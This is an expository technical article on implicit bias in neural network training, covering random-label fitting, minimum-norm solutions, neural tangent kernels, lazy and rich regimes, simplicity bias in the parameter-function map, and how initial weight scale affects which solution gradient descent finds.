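# Feature-learning accounts of implicit bias in neural network training

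## Why training must choose among functions that fit the data

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the training objective does not favor those functions over the others. It matters most for neural networks, because a large network can fit its training data with a huge variety of functions. Many of these would fail on new data, yet ordinary training usually produces one that works, and researchers disagree about why.

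A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that maps an input x, such as an image, to an output, such as a score for each possible label. The weights θ are the network's adjustable numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The usual choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its nonlinearity, and a layer's width is its number of neurons.

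Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a common loss is L(θ) = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random weights θ and repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

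Neural networks used in practice are often overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Fitting n examples puts n conditions on a much larger number of weights, so if one setting of the weights fits, infinitely many others normally fit too. An overparameterized network can usually compute many interpolating functions, which are functions that fit every training example exactly.

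### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much freedom this leaves. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, using the true labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

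| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels fitted the training images, but their test accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing, because random labels contain nothing to learn. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions.

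The result was hard to explain with classical statistical learning theory, which attributes good performance on new data to a restricted model class. If a class of functions is too limited to fit noise, a good fit on the training data is evidence of a real pattern. These networks fit noise easily, so this reasoning does not apply to them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that the same training procedure reached the functions that fit noise, so the reasoning cannot be saved by supposing that training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express.

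Explicit regularization does not let the classical account explain these results either. Such regularization deliberately constrains the fit, for example through weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The runs in the table used none. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the images raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, a useful gain but a small part of its total accuracy.

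Architecture clearly affects test accuracy. The plain network has more weights than Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, but it classifies barely half the test images correctly. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favor some functions over others that fit the same data, and architecture contributes to it. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the training procedure, with no explicit penalty in the objective.

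### One data point and two weights

A linear model with two weights and one training example gives a simple illustration of implicit bias. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0). On the new input (1, 0), these weights give predictions of 1, 0 and 5, and the training example provides no reason to prefer any one of them.

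Gradient descent still converges to one particular fit. The gradient of the loss ½(w·x − 5)² is (w·x − 5)x, the current error times the input, so every update adds a multiple of x = (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1, the initial error is −5 and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The error is then −2.5, and the second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the error, so the weights converge to (1, 2), the only fit that is a multiple of x.

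This fit, (1, 2), also has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). Every other fit differs from it by a multiple of (2, −1), which doesn't change the output on the training example. Because (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), adding any nonzero multiple of it makes the weight vector longer, by Pythagoras. The length of (1, 2) is 2.24, while the other two fits have lengths 2.5 and 5. Zhao (2026) gives the general proof for gradient descent with very small steps in *From Approximation to Emergence*. With many examples, the weights of a linear model that starts from zero stay within the span of the training inputs, and if training reaches a fit, it is the one with the smallest norm.

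The objective contains no penalty on the norm. The preference comes from the starting point and the directions in which the updates can move, and it changes when they do. The same procedure started at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), the fit nearest to that start, and predicts 3 on the new input. Gradient descent can instead end near (0, 2.5) under another parameterization of the same model.

The fit (1, 2) is the simplest by norm, but (0, 2.5) is simpler by number of nonzero weights, so "simplest" means little until a measure is specified. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good performance on new data, though such theorems exist for the small capacity of a whole class of functions. If the true rule is y = 5x₁, the smallest-norm fit is wrong on (1, 0). A full explanation has to establish which function training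 selects and why that function suits the data people have.

A small norm does not by itself mean that a solution will predict well. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a minimum-norm method and no regularization. On raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 percent. After they recoded each image with a wavelet transform, which measures local stripe patterns, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 percent. They used the same rule to choose among fits both times, but with different features. A feature is a quantity computed from the input that the network's output depends on. In the two-weight model, the features are x₁ and x₂, and training cannot change them. A neural network computes its own features in its hidden layers, and training may or may not change them much.

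### Training with fixed features

When the features stay fixed, the mathematics is nearly as tractable as in the two-weight example. The standard device is to linearize the network in its weights around their starting values θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and these entries are the features of the linearized network. They are nonlinear functions of x, but they stay fixed during training, which only changes the coefficient on each one. The argument from the two-weight model therefore applies, and gradient descent moves toward the fit whose weights are closest to θ₀.

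The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity between two inputs as the inner product of these gradients: K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). It shows how much a training step on x also changes the output at x′. In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input itself, so K is 5 between (1, 2) and itself and 1 between (1, 2) and (1, 0). Raising the output on the training example by 5 therefore raises it on the new input by 1, which is the prediction above.

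*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that, under a standard scaling of the initial weights, it converges to a fixed form as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide and stays constant throughout training. In that limit, the network and its linearization train identically.

The kernel also determines the order of learning. Let r be the list of the network's errors on the training examples, and let K now be the table of kernel values between all pairs of them. With very small steps, r changes at the rate −Kr. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. The part of the error along that pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. Suppose two training inputs each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. The pattern with equal errors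 has eigenvalue 1.9, and the pattern with opposite errors has eigenvalue 0.1. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common 19 times as fast as how they differ.

The eigenvalues are spread more widely in real data. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, whose error decays about 42 times as fast as the next pattern's. If training stops early, the network therefore learns the patterns with large eigenvalues but leaves the others, which are typically noisier, mostly unlearned.

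The patterns with large eigenvalues are often also the smooth ones. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits the first observations to two groups working at the same time, and later work used the kernel to explain them. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that, given enough width and data, the eigenvalues govern how fast the training error falls along each eigenvector, whatever the distribution of the inputs. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) puts the time to learn a pattern of high frequency κ on the order of κ² for inputs spread evenly over a circle and κ³ over a sphere. A tenfold rise in frequency therefore increases training time a hundredfold on the circle and a thousandfold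 on the sphere.

According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), very deep networks in the linearized regime favor the principal modes of the dataset (the patterns along which its inputs vary most) rather than low frequencies as such. In a toy dataset built around a nonzero frequency, the network learns frequencies near that one before lower ones.

### Lazy and rich training

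Features can also stay fixed without great width. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that almost any smooth model trains like its linearization if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor α. They called this lazy training.

A model with one weight illustrates why. Let the output be α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, and set the target to 1. The sensitivity of the output to the weight, 2αw, corresponds to the feature. With α = 30, the weight only has to move to about 1.017, and the sensitivity changes by less than 2 percent. With α = 0.1, the weight has to move to about 3.32, and the sensitivity more than triples. Large models behave similarly. Over a fixed stretch of training, their weights move a distance of order 1/α, so the features change little when α is large. This is the lazy regime, in which the network behaves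 like a fixed kernel method. In the rich regime, or feature-learning regime, the features change substantially.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rich and lazy regimes by reproducing an experiment of Chizat and colleagues. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons supplies the correct outputs for two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with 200 neurons trains to match them. Each student neuron has an incoming weight vector that determines which inputs activate it. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student is in the rich regime, and its weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, it is in the lazy regime, and the vectors hardly move. The loss still falls because the student can fit the teacher's outputs with a suitable mixture of its initial random directions.

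The two do not perform equally well on new data. Chizat and colleagues ran a version with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and 50 student neurons. They moved between regimes by changing the size of the initial weights, which acts like an output multiplier in such a network. Test loss rose as the initial weights grew, then leveled off at the value for the linearized model.

A similar gap appears on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7 percent test accuracy with normal training and 61.7 percent in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of feature learning, because the lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent accuracy on their own training data. Many eigenvalues of the linearized problem are so small that the corresponding errors barely shrink during training.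 Part of the gap therefore comes from unfinished training, not from the choice among interpolating functions. Other methods with fixed features did better than the lazy networks, including one that reached 84.2 percent with random, untrained features, but normal training beat them all.

Fixed features therefore cannot fully explain how networks learn. A kernel that never changes cannot describe how a network comes to respond to the directions that matter in its data, and on some tasks it needs many more examples than a network that learns its features. Infinite width does not force a network into the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues explain that even an infinitely wide network keeps learning features if the last layer's weights scale as one over the width, instead of one over its square root.

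### The rival accounts

On one account, gradient descent contributes little to how well a network generalizes. The parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, on this view maps most of weight space to simple functions. A random setting that fit the training data would therefore generalize about as well as a trained one.

The other accounts attribute the choice to training. Gradient descent may keep certain norms small, as it does in the two-weight example, and the scale of the initial weights helps determine which norm. It may turn the network's features toward directions in the input that predict the labels. Or, from small initial weights, it may learn features one at a time and stop when it has enough to fit the data. These mechanisms can work together in one network, and much of the dispute is over how much each contributes. The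 sharpest disagreement is over whether networks whose weights are redrawn at random until they fit the data generalize as well as trained networks. If they do, gradient descent explains little about why trained networks generalize.

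## The parameter-function map: simple functions fill most of the weight space

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, for example, the network's outputs stay the same. Some functions have far more such settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that this imbalance in the parameter-function map is the main reason neural networks generalize. On their account, simple functions take up so much of weight space that almost any search for weights that fit the data will find a simple function.

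P(f) is the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random from a given distribution, such as the Gaussian often used for initialization. It measures how much of weight space f occupies. Researchers usually treat two functions as the same if they give the same labels to a finite list of inputs, which leaves a finite number of functions to compare.

The account works only if random weights tend to produce functions that suit real data. Among the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent must also find each one in roughly the same proportion as random sampling would.

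### A perceptron with three inputs

A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise, which is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has three input bits and no constant term, so it has eight possible input patterns, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Let T be the number of patterns for which it outputs 1. The pattern (0, 0, 0) always gives a sum of zero and an output of 0, so T lies between 0 and 7.

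*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that every possible value of T is equally likely. With n input bits, P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for each t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so with three bits each value has probability 1/8. The proof requires only that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, which holds for a Gaussian centered at zero.

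The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. Suppose the sizes are 4, 2 and 1. All eight sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different T:

| Weights | T | Weights | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 7 | (−4, 2, 1) | 3 |
| (4, 2, −1) | 6 | (−4, 2, −1) | 2 |
| (4, −2, 1) | 5 | (−4, −2, 1) | 1 |
| (4, −2, −1) | 4 | (−4, −2, −1) | 0 |

The same happens with other weight sizes. Let N be the total size of the negative weights. Switching on only the bits with negative weights gives the lowest possible sum, −N. Any other input differs from this one in some set of bits, and each differing bit raises the sum by the size of its weight. The sum is therefore positive when the sizes in the set add up to more than N, so T is the number of sets whose total exceeds N. Ties between totals have probability zero, so each choice of signs gives N a different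 rank among the totals, and so a different T.

Although all values of T are equally likely, the functions have very different probabilities. Only the constant function that always outputs 0 has T = 0, so its probability is the full 1/8. Three functions have T = 1, so their probabilities average 1/24. Six functions have T = 2 and another six have T = 3, so the average in each group is 1/48. The perceptron can compute 32 functions, so the constant function's probability is four times the 1/32 it would have if all functions were equally likely. With seven input bits, its probability is still 1/128, even though the perceptron can compute far more functions.

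This theorem measures simplicity by the imbalance between 0s and 1s in a function's outputs. Very unbalanced functions are simple by most standards, but so are some balanced ones, such as "copy the last bit", which the theorem does not distinguish from complicated balanced functions. How probability divides among functions with the same T depends on the shape of the weight distribution. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, Gaussian weights favored simple functions within such a group more than uniformly distributed weights did. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for unbalanced functions.

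### The simplicity-bias bound

For deeper networks, the argument relies on a much more general result. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound on the probability that a random input to a map produces a particular output. Applied to the parameter-function map, whose inputs are weights and whose outputs are functions, the bound is

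P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints f's full list of outputs. K̃(f) is a computable approximation to K(f). The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the largest probability f can have.

The idea behind the bound comes from data compression. Given a description of the map, we can calculate the probability of every output and assign short codewords to the likely ones. A standard code needs about log₂(1/P) bits for an output of probability P, so an output with probability 1/1024 gets a codeword of about 10 bits. The codeword and the description of the map together make a program that prints the output, so the output's complexity is at most about 10 bits plus the length of the map's description. A complex output has no such short program, so its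 probability must be low.

This reasoning is useful only if the map itself has a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues list four further conditions. The map must have many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in probability, and the number of outputs must be large. The map must be nonlinear. It also must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, like the digits of π, which practical complexity measures rate as complex even though a short program can generate them.

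Neural networks plausibly meet these conditions. The map from weights to functions has a short description (put the weights into the architecture and evaluate it on every input), and an overparameterized network has many more weight settings than functions. The condition about pseudorandom outputs is the least understood. Valle Pérez and colleagues support it by observing that no function in their samples had both high probability and high measured complexity. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats the broader question of which maps show simplicity bias as open.

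Mingard and colleagues point out that the bound has been proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when K(f) is large enough. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so experiments use proxies, and theory does not yet fully explain why these work as well as they do.

The usual proxy is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string of outputs and splits it into "words", starting a new word when it can no longer copy from what it has already read. For a string of 128 bits, the complexity is 7 times the average number of words from reading the string forward and backward. A constant string gets the minimum value of 7. The alternating string 0101… needs three words (0, then 1, then one long copy), so its complexity is 21. The result depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function. Valle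 Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with other proxies, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, but the proxies do not rank all functions alike.

The bound is also only an upper limit on probability. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it without favoring simple functions. If a map strongly favors some outputs, the bound requires those outputs to be simple, but it cannot establish that the map favors any. Individual simple functions can also have probabilities far below the bound. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound have limited total probability because the inputs that produce them must be simple, and most inputs are complex. For deep networks, experiments are needed to establish that the bias exists and measure its strength.

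### Sampling Boolean functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) directly in a network small enough to sample repeatedly, with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one output bit. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of them, then sampled up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

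Some functions appeared over and over in the 10¹⁰ draws, which would almost certainly have produced no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The probabilities closely followed the formula P = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), where r is the function's rank from most to least common. The formula has no free parameters, and it gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 percent. If it holds for every rank, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ draws can reveal only about ten of them.

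All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions with several variances gave nearly the same curve. When trained with a version of SGD that revisits examples the network gets wrong, the network generalized well on simple target functions and poorly on complex or random ones.

The evidence for larger networks is less direct. The researchers drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, and recorded how each resulting network labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labelings with higher estimated probability had a lower critical sample ratio, the fraction of images for which a small change to the image can change the label. Teney and colleagues (2024) examined random fully connected networks without requiring them to fit any data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce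 Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Teney and colleagues studied the networks' frequency content and found a bias toward simple functions by several measures.

A preference for simple functions helps a network predict unseen outputs only if real targets are simple too, because every learning method does equally badly when averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets. There is some evidence that real targets are simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that MNIST images, despite having 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions.

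### Guess and Check

Guess and Check draws random weights until a draw fits all the training data. It uses no gradients, so any success on new data must come from the parameter-function map. A counting argument shows when it will succeed.

Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. Guess and Check then needs at most 1/p draws on average, because it stops when it finds a function that fits the data, and the true function does. It therefore chooses among roughly 1/p candidates. Since the draws do not depend on the data, we can treat these candidates as chosen in advance. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Eliminating all the bad candidates therefore requires N to grow with log(1/p).

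For example, let p be one in a million. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs fits 160 examples with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that any of a million such functions fits is therefore at most about 5 percent. If p falls to one in a trillion, Guess and Check has to make a million times as many draws, but the number of examples needed rises only to 291.

A full proof has to allow for the random number of draws. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that with probability at least 1 − δ, Guess and Check returns a function with error below ε whenever

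N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

With an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, this gives 249 and 387 examples for the two cases above. They also proved that, among weights that fit the data, the share with error above any fixed threshold falls exponentially as N grows. Provided that p is not too small for the amount of data, this establishes the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of these weights, measured by volume, generalize well.

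This argument partly answers the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good performance. The argument depends on the true function's share of weight space, and simplicity is only evidence about which functions have a large share. If a complicated function had a large share, Guess and Check would learn it as quickly as a simple function with the same share.

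Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p is large enough in a network of finite width when a much narrower "teacher" network can compute the target. They restricted each weight to one of Q values, including zero, as computers do when they store numbers at limited precision. A wide "student" network computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the rest are disconnected. The incoming weights of the disconnected neurons can take any of the Q values, so the function occupies a large share of weight space.

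If every neuron also has its own scaling factor, a single zero disconnects it. In that case,

log(1/p) ≤ [Σ (d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ)] log Q

where the sum runs over layers, d*ₗ is the teacher's width at layer l, and dₗ is the student's. The teacher's widths multiply each other, but the student's only add. Take a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers, each with 10 neurons in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. The student has about a million weights, but the sum is only 4,212. With four possible values per weight, the bound guarantees an error below 10 percent from about 58,500 examples. A standard bound that counts every setting of the student's weights would require about 14 million. Without scaling factors, the student has to set more weights to zero to disconnect a neuron, and the corresponding sum is 11,121.

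These results do not require infinite width, but they assume a narrow teacher that nobody has exhibited for a realistic task. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match actual results on ImageNet. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 30 percent, the teacher could have one eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. Such a network can compute complicated functions, but it may not be able to label ImageNet correctly with any setting of its weights. Buzaglo and colleagues also give a version for continuous weights, limited to two-layer networks and data that stay some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. On ordinary Gaussian data, that distance was so small that the result was no better than the version with discrete weights.

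Real labels also contain mistakes, and a network that fits every label fits the mistakes too. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) extends the analysis to random networks that fit noisy labels. Under similar assumptions about a teacher, the overfitting is "tempered", meaning that the noise raises the error on new data but keeps it below chance level.

Guess and Check is too slow for ordinary datasets, and direct comparisons with gradient descent have used only small training sets. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a mathematical approximation. When an infinitely wide network has random weights, its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the network's function a Gaussian process. They could therefore estimate P(S), the probability that random weights fit a training set S, without sampling any networks.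 A bound similar to the one above, with P(S) in place of p, then limits the average error of random networks that fit S.

They calculated this bound for 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, so guessing would give an error of 50 percent. They compared it with the error of a convolutional network trained by SGD.

| Dataset | Error after SGD | Bound for random weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
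| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bound ranks the datasets correctly, and it rises with the actual error as more training labels are randomized. On CIFAR-10, however, the error it guarantees is barely better than guessing. The bound also applies to SGD only if SGD finds functions that fit the training data with about the same probabilities as random sampling does.

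### Does SGD choose functions in the same proportions?

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption in 2020 by estimating two probabilities for the same function f. The first is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, this is P(f)/P(S) if f fits S and zero otherwise. The second is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at f.

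In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned from 10,000 training images to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each function was identified by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions fit the training data. The probability that SGD finds a given function was estimated by training a million networks from different initial weights, stopping each one when it first classified every training image correctly, and counting how often each set of test labels appeared. The probability for random weights was estimated from a million samples of the corresponding Gaussian process.

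A function's probability under SGD usually agreed with its probability under random sampling to within a factor of ten. That is a small difference here, because the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Under both methods, a few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the total probability. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 percent under random sampling. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling.

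Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with several variants of SGD, with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with a recurrent network on movie reviews, and with a fully connected network on a small set of ionosphere radar measurements. Their explanation is that regions of weight space differ in volume by so many orders of magnitude that the large ones attract most training runs, whatever path the runs take.

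This explanation implies that the agreement should weaken when the differences in volume are smaller. The agreement did weaken when 20 percent of the MNIST training labels were randomized. The average error was then 5.8 percent for random sampling and 13.4 percent for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found covered 99.3 percent of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3 percent under training. The trained networks often reached functions that random weights almost never compute, so the agreement on clean labels does not extend to every task that a network can fit.

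Even on clean labels, the remaining differences matter in practice. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Both figures are small compared with the 50 percent error of guessing, but the second is more than twice the first. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a second-order effect. They distinguish why overparameterized networks generalize at all, which they think the parameter-function map explains, from how to make a network that already generalizes do better.

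The larger concern is that Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate how often random weights compute each function, instead of measuring this in the actual network. They chose wide layers to make this infinite-width approximation accurate. Valle Pérez and colleagues had tested the approximation on only ten images, by drawing 10 million networks with hidden layers of 784 neurons, and it closely matched the frequencies of different labelings. Mingard and colleagues also note that another group found larger differences between SGD and random sampling when it sampled networks of finite width.

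The approximation also depends on the assumed spread of the weights. On the seven-bit Boolean task, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement when the standard deviation was 10 and much worse agreement when it was 1. When they measured the spread of weights after SGD training on images and put those values into their error bound, the bound rose above 50 percent at every level of label noise. They acknowledged that SGD might therefore prefer better solutions than the parameter-function map alone would predict.

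### Weakening the bias

Agreement between two sets of probabilities cannot show that simplicity bias causes good generalization, since some other property of the network might produce both. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by changing the strength of the bias. The study used networks with the tanh nonlinearity, a smooth S-shaped curve, and varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights. When σ_w is large, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. Random weights then favor simple functions less strongly.

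Another experiment also used Boolean functions of seven inputs, with a network of ten layers of 40 neurons. The network was trained on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test patterns. With σ_w = 1, the network generalized well on simple targets. With σ_w = 8, it did significantly worse on them and usually learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, it did poorly at both settings.

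The chaotic network still gave the simplest functions an estimated 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. The measurements for σ_w = 1 are close to this. If the bias is slightly weaker, complex functions become more likely in total. For example, if each function has probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), all the functions with complexity 100 together are 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as all those with complexity 20. A network can therefore give each simple function a higher probability than each complex one and still usually compute a complex one.

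This balance also let Mingard and colleagues predict what training would find. For each complexity K, they multiplied the prior probability P(K) that random weights produce a function of that complexity by the likelihood that such a function fits the training data:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here m is the number of training examples and ε(K) is the error of the most accurate functions with complexity K. The likelihood falls quickly as error increases. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has only about a 0.1 percent probability of fitting 64 random examples. The prior comes from random weights and the likelihood from the target function, so the calculation uses nothing about gradient descent. But it reproduced the main features of the results from 1,000 training runs, for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w.

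The evidence is weaker for images. In fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger σ_w and greater depth both increased the test error. On MNIST, larger σ_w also made random networks more likely to compute complex functions. However, the likelihoods could not be calculated, so the experiments could not test whether the prior accounts for the size of the effect. Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves through weight space, which could affect the error independently of the prior.

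The method leaves out feature learning, because hidden features in an infinitely wide Gaussian process do not adapt to the data. Agreement with the Gaussian process is therefore most likely where learned features make little difference. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and they think SGD probably makes feature learning possible. In a preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) wrote that their methods "are unlikely to solve" the problem of how feature learning improves generalization.

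In a ReLU classifier without constant terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses, so P(f) is the same for large and small initial weights. If the size of the initial weights changes which classifier training finds, the parameter-function map cannot be the reason.

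## Initial weight scale and the norms that gradient descent keeps small

The size of the initial weights changes which classifier training finds. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons on MNIST, multiplying the standard initial weights by a factor α. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy at every scale, but its test error was about 1.4 percent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for α of 50 or more. Leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output layer gave 2.7 percent, so training the features helped little at large α. Woodworth and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each α, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

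Results like this support the view that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing a measure of size that is not in the objective. In the two-weight example, that measure is the Euclidean norm. Changing how the weights depend on the trained parameters changes the measure, which can then depend on the initialization scale.

### Two weights, each a product

Suppose we keep the same model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the same training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5, but write each weight as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and train u and v instead of w. The model can still compute the same functions. Each uᵢ starts at 2α and each vᵢ at 0, so the weights start at (0, 0) for any α. Woodworth and colleagues write each weight as p² − q², with p and q both starting at α. This is the same model, because p² − q² = (p + q)(p − q).

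Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the error. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), uᵢ changes at the rate −r xᵢvᵢ and vᵢ at the rate −r xᵢuᵢ, so wᵢ changes at the rate −r xᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). Ordinary linear regression follows the same rule without the factor uᵢ² + vᵢ². This factor acts as a separate learning rate for each weight and rises as that weight grows.

If α is large, the factor starts at 4α² for both weights and barely changes before the model fits the example. The weights then grow in the ratio of the inputs, 1 to 2, and end near (1, 2). If α is small, the parameters have to grow exponentially to many times their initial size. The second weight has twice the exponent of the first, so it fits the example almost alone, and training ends near (0, 2.5).

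The exact solution is wᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν), where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and ν is the number that makes the weights fit the example.

| α | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.423) | 0.155 |
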